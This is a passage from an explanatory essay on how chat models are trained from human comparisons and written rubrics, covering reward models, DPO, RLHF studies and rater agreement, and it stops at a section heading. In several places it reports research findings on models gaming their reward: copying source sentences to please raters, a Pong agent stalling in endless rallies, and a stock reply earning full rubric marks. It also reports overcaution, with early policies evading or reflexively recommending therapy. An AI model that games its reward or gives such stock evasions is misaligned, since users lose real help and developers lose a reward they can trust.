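A single score also cannot represent every group's preferences. For example, the two-to-one votes of Ruth, Daniel and Ines form a cycle. All three send the same message, so a reward model that fits their votes has to give the three replies equal scores. It would then predict an even split for every pair, when the majority is actually 67 percent. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that differences between raters often produce such cycles, and suggest models that compare two replies directly instead of scoring each one.

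### The reward and the KL penalty

Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes replies to new prompts and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning makes the words of high-scoring replies more probable. The usual objective, which training makes as large as possible, is:

E[r] − β × KL(policy, starting model)

E[r] is the average score of the policy's replies. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. It is the average, over the policy's replies, of log(policy's probability of the reply / starting model's probability of it). The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

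Suppose the starting model sends the sympathetic reply 20 percent of the time and the flattering one 80 percent, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2 as before. If the policy does not change, its average score is 0.4 and the KL term is zero, so the objective is 0.4. If it always sends the sympathetic reply, its average score rises to 1.2, but the KL term is log(1/0.2), or 1.61. With β at 0.5, the objective is then 1.2 − 0.5 × 1.61, or 0.40, about the same as with no change. The objective reaches its maximum of 0.61 when the policy sends the sympathetic reply 65 percent of the time.

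The best policy has a general formula:

best policy(reply) = starting model(reply) × exp(r(reply) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is small, even a modest difference in score has a large effect on the probabilities. The sympathetic reply has a probability of 40 percent when β is 1 and more than 99.9 percent when β is 0.1.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of reply, and it keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to define part of the task. They asked people to judge only the style of a text, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

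Developers do not agree on how large the KL penalty needs to be. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.001. The KL term usually stayed below 100 in their training, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

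r(reply) = β × log(policy(reply) / starting model(reply)) + β × log Z

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and anyone can read that reward off its probabilities. Z would be very expensive to compute for a real language model, because it is a sum over all possible replies. But Z is the same for two replies to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels out:

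P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × log(policy(A) / starting model(A)) − β × log(policy(B) / starting model(B)))

The developer puts this into the same loss as before and adjusts the policy itself until it predicts people's choices. In the example with β at 0.5, the probability of the sympathetic reply rose from 20 to 65 percent, and that of the flattering one fell from 80 to 35. The two terms are 0.59 and −0.41, so they differ by 1.0, which matches the difference in scores the example started with.

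DPO still needs someone to compare replies, but it makes training simpler because the model does not have to write new replies while it learns. Rafailov and colleagues report that it did as well as or better than standard RLHF at summarization and single replies in dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the system, so they could measure success exactly. The tasks were eight simulated robot problems, such as walking, and seven Atari games. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds.

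With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated automatically from the true reward, they did slightly better than robots trained on that reward directly, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to success.

The Atari results were more mixed. After 5,500 human comparisons, the system had learned a good deal in most games, but in Q*bert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same kind of system trained on the real score. A system trained on the score rarely passes another car by chance, so it seldom learns that passing raises the score, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing.

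The researchers also taught behaviours for which they had no reward function. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to train a car to drive level with the other cars instead of passing them. These cases most directly support the view that people can recognise good behaviour they can't specify. However, the researchers made the comparisons themselves, and anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its foot.

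The team had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them only at the beginning, the system sometimes learned to play Pong in endless rallies, where it neither lost nor scored points.

### Summaries that beat the human originals

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. Raters preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original model's text in 88 percent of cases when the goal was positive sentiment, and in 86 percent when it was vivid description. The result was less satisfying for summaries, where a model trained on 60,000 choices mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some raters checked for it as a quick test of accuracy. Raters preferred the copied sentences to summaries that people had written.

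Stiennon and colleagues took up the same task with larger models and closer supervision of the raters. They used Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary, and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. They then measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. The rate was 61 percent for a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on the comparisons, and 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate the authors' summaries.

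The larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, won about 70 percent of comparisons. Some of that came from writing longer summaries, but at equal length it still won about 65 percent. Raters gave the top mark of 7 to 45 percent of its summaries, compared with 23 percent of the authors' own and 20 percent of those from an imitation model of the same size.

This is strong evidence for the view, at least for summaries. Models trained to imitate the human-written summaries did not match them, but a smaller model trained on human comparisons surpassed them. Summaries are easier to judge than consolation, though, because raters could check each one against the whole post and judged how well it would inform someone who had not read the post.

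### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to almost any written request. They began with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 175 billion parameters, and smaller versions of it. About 40 contractors wrote example replies for supervised fine-tuning, which used some 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. Ranking four replies yields 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, which takes less work than judging each pair separately. The reward model had 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 more prompts without human labels.

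OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest one to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

The most relevant result for the argument from recognition is that InstructGPT won 73 percent of the time against the 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations. This shows that training on human comparisons could still improve a model considerably after it had learned to imitate demonstrations. It does not establish that a comparison is more useful than a demonstration for the same effort, because InstructGPT had also received more human judgement.

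Ziegler and colleagues warned that a model's success with the raters who trained it shows only that it has learned to please them. Ouyang and colleagues partly met this objection by hiring new contractors who had supplied no training data, and these preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors who had. But the contractors were still judging other people's requests, and could only guess what the writer wanted. Chat also made up only 8.4 percent of the prompts used for the reward model.

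### Comparisons within a conversation

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied the method to open-ended dialogue. Crowd workers talked to a 52-billion-parameter language model about anything they liked, asking for help or advice. At each turn the model produced two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one, which then became part of the conversation. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The team did not define "helpful" or "harmful" and mostly let the workers decide what the words meant.

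They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, these workers judged replies to their own messages, so they knew what they had wanted. But they talked to the model because it was their job, and presumably few of them were in Ruth's situation.

The reward model's scores predicted the workers' choices well. When the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, workers chose the higher-scored reply about 73 percent of the time where the difference in scores predicted that rate. The model was also almost as accurate late in a conversation as near the beginning. About 57 percent of the time, workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers hired to play a helpful and honest assistant. Bai and colleagues caution that this figure may not represent real use.

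They also tested whether fresh comparisons help. Each week they retrained the reward model and the policy, then had workers talk to the new version. In a controlled experiment, they trained one policy on comparisons of the first model's replies and another on an equal number of comparisons from all stages of the project. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. But as the replies improved, workers' choices between them became harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with the workers on 74 percent of pairs from the earliest models and 67 percent of pairs from the latest.

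Early in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. This would have affected a user like Ruth. Bai and colleagues trace the problem to how they collected the data on harm. Because workers always picked the worse reply, the model learned what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful answer would look like. A stock response was enough to score very well on harmlessness. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

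The failure shows a limit of comparisons in general. People can choose only among the replies they see, so if none of those is good, we can't learn from their choices what a good reply would be like.

### Why a judge can be easier to learn than a writer

Comparisons add information that imitation lacks, because a collection of human replies doesn't show which ones are worse. The reason to train a reward model on the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning is less obvious, since DPO can train the policy on them directly. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. The replies that the policy generates during training don't add any either, because the reward model scores them, not a person.

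Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, where policies and reward models can represent the same set of reward functions and training always finds the optimum. They then compared the routes in practice, on summaries of Reddit posts. For one route, they trained a model by DPO on human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new pair for DPO. They kept everything else the same, including the training algorithm.

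Training with the reward model consistently gave a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap was about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all of the comparisons or only a fraction. Extra training steps did not explain the gap, and nearly tripling the number of posts for which the policy wrote summaries barely changed the result.

One proposed explanation is a gap between generating and verifying, meaning that recognising a good answer takes a simpler rule than producing one. In a maze, for example, a network can learn to judge routes by seeing only that people prefer those that reach the exit without passing through a wall. To learn to walk the maze from examples, it needs to know the right direction at every junction. If networks learn simple rules from less data, the reward model will be more accurate than a policy trained on the same comparisons. Reinforcement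 learning then finds a policy that satisfies the simple rule.

Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. Swamy and colleagues also made two predictions about when the advantage should disappear.

The first test used two-word summaries, which are hardly more complicated to write than to judge. Using the reward model gained at most about 1 percentage point. The second test replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order. To judge by that rule, a network would have to know the reference summary for each post, and it could then simply write that summary itself. The reward model brought no improvement in this test.

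They report finding the least evidence against this hypothesis, which they tested only on summaries. They expect the advantage to be greater in long conversations, which require more planning. The ROUGE-L result suggests a possible exception. If the best reply depends on a fact about the user, such as whether Ruth has talked to anyone, a judge needs that fact as much as a writer does, so judging may be no easier than writing.

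The hypothesis is also about networks, whereas Christiano and colleagues relied on a human ability. The method requires both that people can recognise the better reply and that a network can learn from their choices what they recognised.

### How far current systems depend on human comparisons

Recent technical reports show that developers still use learned preferences for open-ended requests, as DeepSeek did for R1, but that models now do much of the judging.

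*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using human comparisons to calibrate two models. The first is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment of a reply and supplies the reward during reinforcement learning. The second is a model judge that compares finished versions of the system on 455 open-ended prompts. People's choices still define the target, but the reward model judges the replies on which the policy trains. The developers report that conversation improved steadily, provided the reward model was strong enough to rank replies accurately and resist reward hacking. The evidence for this comes largely from the judge, which is not a fully independent check because the developers calibrated it on human labels too.

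*Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new human labels. For open-ended quality, which no program can verify, it trained the policy on scores from an existing public reward model with 8 billion parameters, with a deduction for length. It took its prompts from the conversations that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, but did not train on the crowd workers' choices in those conversations, because the reward model scored the policy's new replies instead. Any human judgement in this stage of training therefore came from whatever data other people had used to build the reward model.

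Researchers also continue to build reward models from modest amounts of human data. *RRC* (2026), a study of generative reward models for open-ended chat, used 40,500 labelled comparisons with written explanations from the public HelpSteer3 collection, about a quarter as many comparisons as Bai and colleagues had gathered.

In the systems these three documents describe, developers now use people's choices between two replies to build or check an automatic judge. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that its judge works from a list of nine attributes of a good reply, so the developers have written down some of what people recognise. None of the documents describes the training of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so they do not show how many human comparisons the largest companies still collect.

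## The view that written criteria applied by a model can replace raw preferences

When a rater picks the sympathetic reply for Ruth over the practical one, the developer records the choice but not the reason. The rater may have liked the warmth, the question about the mother, or just the length. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices learns some mixture of these reasons, and nobody can tell from its scores what the mixture is. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) makes this complaint about RLHF in general, arguing that even when developers publish their tens of thousands of labels, no one can feasibly work out what objective the labels together define.

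Suppose the developer instead writes a criterion that a reply should acknowledge the death before giving advice. Daniel can read it and object that he has had enough condolences and wants help with his manager. If the developer agrees, they can change the criterion the same day, without paying for new comparisons. On this view, developers can write part of the objective in ordinary language, as long as a model can apply it.

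Criteria written in ordinary language also avoid some failures of the older hand-written rewards. Jaques and her colleagues could reward questions only by counting question words and question marks. A written criterion can require a question that follows from what the user said, and a language model can check this at least roughly.

A list of written criteria is called a rubric, a term from education, where it means a marking scheme. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics moved from testing language models to training them. In the most finely divided rubrics, the judge decides only whether a reply meets each criterion, not how good the reply is overall.

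### Sparrow's rules and Anthropic's principles

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot for factual questions built on a 70-billion-parameter language model. It divides the goal of helpful, correct and harmless dialogue into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Each rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then recorded whether it had. A rule model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a dialogue broke a given rule. The reward for reinforcement learning combined the average rule score with the score from an ordinary reward model trained on preferences.

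Specific rules made raters agree with each other more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.53 when they judged whether a dialogue broke any specific rule about harm, and 0.37 when they judged the same dialogues against one general rule not to be harmful. After Sparrow was trained, people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations.

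The rules also had gaps. Raters who attacked the general rule produced 566 dialogues, at least 19 of which contained harms that no specific rule covered. Rules about single conversations can't catch a pattern across many, so Sparrow could avoid stereotyped statements in every reply and still lean towards stereotyped answers overall. On one test of this bias, where 0 is balanced and 1 is always stereotyped, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10.

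Sparrow's rule model still learned from human judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic used no human labels for harm and relied instead on about ten written principles. The team gave harmful requests, such as asking for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, to a model trained only to be helpful. The model answered, then criticised and rewrote its answer using a randomly chosen principle, usually several times. The team fine-tuned a model on the final versions. That model then wrote pairs of replies, and a language model picked the reply that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human judgments about harm in training the reward model, but people still made the comparisons for helpfulness.

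Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human labels for harm. It explained its objections to harmful requests, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant had often evaded such requests because crowd workers had rewarded evasion. But Bai and colleagues told the workers who judged the new assistant to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the training and the standard for judging replies had both changed. Bai and colleagues described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and thought a wider group of people should redevelop them.

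### From a list of criteria to a policy update

Sparrow's rules and Anthropic's principles applied to every conversation, but much of the work since 2025 uses a separate rubric for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to turn such a rubric into a reward.

1. A person or a model writes criteria for one prompt and gives each a weight.
2. The policy writes several replies to the prompt (16 in their experiments).
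3. A model judge marks each reply on each criterion, with 1 if it meets the criterion and 0 if it does not.
4. A program computes the weighted total and divides it by the sum of the weights.
5. Reinforcement learning makes replies with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

The reward for a reply is therefore:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight and c is the reply's score on that criterion. With a single criterion, such as whether the final answer matches the known solution, the formula is the same as a verifiable reward.

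Suppose a developer writes four criteria for the message about the mother's death. The policy produces the three earlier replies and a stock reply that offers condolences in one line, recommends a to-do list, and asks what the mother was like.

| Criterion | Weight | Sympathetic | Practical | Flattering | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the death | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests something to do at work | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
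| Asks about the user or the mother | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not praise the user for being back | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 10/14 = 0.71 | 7/14 = 0.50 | 0/14 = 0 | 14/14 = 1 |

The stock reply gets full marks, although it reads like a form letter and offers a to-do list, which is poor help for someone in grief. The average reward is 0.55, so the stock reply is 0.45 above average and the sympathetic one only 0.16. Training would therefore push the policy hardest towards the stock reply.

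The developer can at least see how the stock reply earned its marks, and can add a criterion that penalizes it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software package for marking with rubrics, allows negative weights. It divides the total by the sum of the positive weights only and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the developer subtracts 6 for any reply that could have gone to any bereaved person, the stock reply falls to (14 − 6)/14, or 0.57, and the sympathetic reply scores higher.

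The new criterion is harder to apply than the other four, however, because the developer has named a quality without explaining how to recognise it. A judge can easily check whether a reply mentions the death, but needs something like a good rater's taste to decide whether the reply was written for this person.

A criterion requiring the reply to suit the sender's situation would not help, because Ruth, Daniel and Ines all sent the same message. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, which would be the right answer here.

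### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests replies to conversations about health, using criteria written for each conversation. According to Gunjal and colleagues, it contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or roughly ten per conversation. A GPT-4 model marks the replies against these criteria. Because the clinicians decide in advance what a good reply to each conversation needs, no one has to compare replies afterwards.

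Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to test models they had trained with their own rubrics. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each, based on a reference answer. One prompt describes a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. To meet the essential criteria, a reply must use the right formula and recommend about 150 milliequivalents. A less important criterion is explaining why doctors correct the acidity only partially at first.

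The model being trained was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. In the simplest baseline, the same judge scored each reply out of ten without any criteria. The best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher (relative) than such baselines on HealthBench. In a parallel experiment with science prompts, it scored up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Using one list of general criteria, including conciseness, for every prompt worked less well than using a separate rubric for each prompt.

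In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark out of ten instead of using the weighted sum. The researchers did not have to set weights by hand, but they also could not see how the judge had balanced the criteria. Developers who want a reward they can inspect may still prefer the sum.

A smaller experiment tested who should write the criteria. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

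| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with using neither, a reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 percentage points, and the two together added 12. The model's rubrics were about as good as the human ones, but only when the model had an expert's answer to work from. No such answer exists for Ruth's message unless someone first decides what the best reply is.

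When the researchers removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the score rose slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 percent.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench replies in the main comparison, so part of the 31 percent gain may come from replies that suit this judge. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but depends less on the judge, because the correct answers are known. Gunjal and colleagues limited their study to medicine and science and left general dialogue for later work.

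### Criteria for one pair of replies

Anyone writing a rubric before seeing the replies has to guess which differences will matter. In *Open Rubric System*, an Alibaba project by Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), the judge writes the criteria after reading two replies. Only a general guide, called a meta-rubric, stays fixed. It covers how to write criteria, which ones to favour, and which faults are never acceptable.

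The judge lists the differences between the two replies and writes weighted criteria about them. It then scores the first reply against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average. If the judge compared the sympathetic reply with the stock one, it might give personal attention a weight of 3 and practical help a weight of 2. If the sympathetic reply scored 2 for attention and −1 for help, the result would be (3 × 2 − 2 × 1)/5, or 0.8 in its favour. A program separately checks requirements such as length and format.

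Jia and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks that measure how often a judge picks the better of two replies. With an unmodified Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters as judge, the system averaged 89.4, compared with 84.3 for the strongest public reward model they tested. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B as judge, it averaged 82.6, compared with 77.6 for a reward model built from Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs.

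They also trained a policy with each kind of reward, keeping the starting model and the training data the same.

| Test | Reward model | Open Rubric System |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging other texts) | 43.8 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 79.1 |
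| Average | 68.4 | 71.3 |

Nearly three quarters of the gain in the average comes from JudgeMark, which tests how well a model marks writing. The score for emotional understanding, which is closest to what Ruth needs, fell by a point. Jia and colleagues report that the new policy gave richer responses with clearer positions, but they base this on examples. The benchmark results are good evidence that written criteria can make a better judge, but the training results are much weaker evidence that the policy became better at conversation.

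### Criteria that every reply meets

A criterion stops being useful once the policy learns to meet it. If all the replies to Ruth's message acknowledge the death, each gets the same 5 points, and the points cancel when training compares each reply with the average. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such criteria during training. They tested the method mainly on writing video scripts, a task that, like conversation, has many good answers and no program to check them.

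The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, wrote eight scripts for each request, and a larger Qwen model marked them. When all eight got full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 looked for remaining differences between them and wrote up to three new criteria. The larger Qwen model then marked the same scripts again. In one case, every script contained all the requested elements, so GPT-5.4 added a criterion for whether the ending explained the earlier events. A script that revealed its ghost to be a fear of failure got no marks on this criterion because it left the supernatural events unexplained.

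| Training | Average script score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| New criteria describe good qualities | 74.0 |
| New criteria describe flaws | 75.8 |

Criteria about flaws may have worked better because they did not prescribe how the policy should fix them. The human test is a useful check because GPT-5.4 both wrote the training rubrics and assigned these scores, using twelve fixed criteria. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred the script from the flaw-based method in 38 pairs and the one from fixed rubrics in 13. The other 9 were tied or unresolved.

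Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, kept every criterion but introduced them one at a time. They trained another Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to write short stories. A frozen copy of the starting model judged each story against seven others for the same prompt, separately on each criterion. A story that won five of its seven comparisons on a criterion scored 5/7 on it. The newest criterion always had half the total weight, so with three criteria the weights were ¼, ¼ and ½. They added a criterion every 100 steps because longer training on a single one had begun to lower the overall quality of the stories.

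The main baseline was the paper's own version of Rubrics as Rewards, which used a fixed rubric and absolute marks. On FictionBench, a story-writing test judged by GPT-5.2, the new method won 73.9 percent of comparisons with the starting model, and the baseline won 57.5 percent. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the new method and the starting model, and preferred the new method's story 70.5 percent of the time. They did not compare the new method with the baseline, so the evidence that it beats the baseline comes from model judges.

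Those judges also gave different results when they scored stories than when they compared them. In direct comparisons, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the new method's stories to the starting model's 59.2 percent of the time. When it scored the stories against a rubric, the new method's averaged 40.0 out of 100 and the starting model's averaged 40.8.

Motwani and colleagues also trained models for HealthBench, using 13 general criteria drawn from the benchmark's rubrics. Their method improved the starting model's score by 14.6 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for training on HealthBench's individual criteria for each conversation and 8.3 percent for the fixed-rubric baseline.

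This seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that general criteria did worse than individual ones. But the 13 criteria were closer to the test than a requirement such as conciseness, and introducing them gradually may also have helped. Motwani and colleagues point out that criteria in health are easier to check than those for stories. A judge can more reliably verify that a reply lists a treatment's side effects than decide whether a plot is clear. The criteria that matter most for Ruth are probably more like those for stories.

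### How much human judgement remains

The projects differ in where they still use people.

| Project | Who wrote the criteria | Who or what applied them in training | Human check of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Researchers, with legal advice on some rules | A model trained on human verdicts | Paid raters |
| Constitutional AI | Researchers | A language model | Crowd workers |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Mostly GPT-4o and o3-mini, from reference answers | GPT-4o-mini | Clinicians' criteria, marked by a model |
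| Open Rubric System | Experts wrote a guide, which a model revised | An unmodified Qwen3 model | Benchmarks with labelled pairs |
| RARE | GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | Five students, 60 pairs |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | Researchers | A frozen copy of the starting model | Three annotators, 500 pairs each |

With written criteria, far fewer people decide what counts as a good reply. Forty contractors ranked replies for InstructGPT, whereas a few researchers can write ten principles in an afternoon. This makes the objective easier to read but gives each writer more influence. Disagreements among raters show up in the data, but a short list may leave out what its writers did not think of, as Sparrow's rules did.

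The judges also learned from people. The model used in *Constitutional AI* had already been trained on human comparisons for helpfulness. Motwani and colleagues say their method needs no human annotations, but the starting model that served as judge was already an assistant trained to follow instructions. Developers usually build such assistants from human examples and preferences, directly or through other models. When a judge decides whether a reply acknowledges a death kindly, it relies mostly on its earlier training, not the written criterion, for what "kindly" means. The approach also depends on how well such judges agree with people, which is a separate question.

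In Open Rubric System, human preferences were also used to revise the written criteria instead of a network's parameters. Jia and colleagues started with a guide written by experts. A model then proposed additions, deletions and changes, and a search kept the versions whose verdicts most often matched human choices on about 2,000 pairs. On one benchmark, the expert version scored 85.4 and the revised version 90.7.

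A critic could conclude that written criteria have not replaced preferences. If human choices determine the wording of the criteria, raters who like flattery will tend to favour criteria that permit it. The search for wording may also keep a sentence because it matches the raters' preferences, without anyone understanding why it works.

Defenders can answer that using preferences to test a rubric is different from training on them alone. Two thousand choices are few enough for people to check, and when a rubric's result differs from a rater's choice, someone can find the sentence that caused the difference and decide whether the rubric or the rater was wrong. A developer who finds a mistake in a reward model usually has to collect more comparisons and train it again. This seems to be the strongest argument for rubrics, though it holds only while the judge applies each criterion as intended.

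HealthBench relies least on preferences because clinicians write the criteria in advance. They can draw on evidence about which treatments work and which doses are safe. Grief counsellors could also write criteria for replies to Ruth's message, but they would have less evidence about which single reply helps a stranger who has given no details.

Better criteria would not settle whose needs come first either. Bai and colleagues argue that developers cannot avoid choosing principles for a general system, even if they leave them hidden or implicit. A rubric makes the choice visible. With the four weights above, the reply that is best for Ruth scores 0.71 and the one that is best for Daniel scores 0.50. Daniel can see that the suggestion for work has a weight of 4, and he can dispute it. The reply that is best for him would score higher only if that weight were above 7.

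## Whether people and model judges can recognise a good conversation

Preference comparisons and rubrics both depend on a judge, either a person or a language model, that can tell a good reply from a poor one. Researchers have tested both kinds of judge, mostly by measuring how often judges agree with each other or with an outside standard.

### How often raters agree

The teams that developed RLHF checked their data by measuring how often raters agreed. Two raters guessing between two replies would agree half the time. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a method that collects judgements of helpfulness and safety separately, and *HREF* (2024) is a benchmark for following instructions. Both report the same measure for later collections.

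| Study | What the raters compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Replies to written requests | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues | Replies in open conversation (researcher and crowd worker) | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Replies, by one overall preference | 62% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Replies, by helpfulness only | 69% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Replies, by safety only | 67% |
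| *HREF* | Replies in 11 categories of task | 67% (60 to 74%) |

Ouyang and colleagues considered their agreement rate quite high, while Bai and colleagues called theirs poor. Ziegler and colleagues asked paid labellers to pick the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25 percent agreement. The labellers agreed with each other and with the researchers 38 to 46 percent of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other about 61 percent of the time.

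Agreement also depends on how different the replies are. In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 80 percent of the time when they compared an imitation model's summary with a person's, but about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy. Reinforcement learning relies mostly on the second kind of comparison, because it has to rank several replies from one policy.

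### Mistakes and differences in values

Suppose that one reply in each pair is really better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72 percent then means p is 0.83, so each rater is right about five times in six. The developer can remove many mistakes by using more raters, since the majority of three would be right 92 percent of the time.

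But the formula fits another situation equally well. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, and 83 percent of people prefer reply A while 17 percent prefer reply B. Two people chosen at random again agree 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three again picks A 92 percent of the time, but now the vote hides what a sixth of the population wants. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Both explanations predict about 78 percent, so we can't tell from the improvement which is right.

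Discussion is more informative. Stiennon and colleagues agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had talked over, which suggests that they had often disagreed at first because one of them had missed something. But they shared an idea of what makes a good summary, and people sometimes give way in a discussion. Ruth and Daniel could discuss the three replies at length and still want different ones. In a population divided equally among people like Ruth, Daniel and Ines, two raters would agree only 56 percent of the time even if neither made a mistake.

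Developers can also lose information by trying to eliminate disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that selecting for agreement may leave comparisons that teach only superficial differences. For instance, nearly everyone prefers a reply without spelling mistakes, but that preference teaches a model little about how to console someone.

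To find real differences in values, researchers have to record who is rating. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed them about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model, and had them rate replies in 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. The ranking of the models depended partly on which participants the researchers counted. But participants chose their own topics, so some differences between groups may reflect topics rather than values.

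For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger sample of about 15,000 people in five countries. They found that people's preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 language models. If every candidate reply reflects the same outlook, raters can't express a different outlook by choosing between them. The team therefore deliberately generated varied candidates, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

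The founding studies could hardly have detected such differences. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. The small gap is good evidence that the contractors had similar tastes, but there were only about 40, and most had passed a screening test. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowd workers supplied about 80 percent of the data at one stage of the project.

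### What ratings reward besides quality

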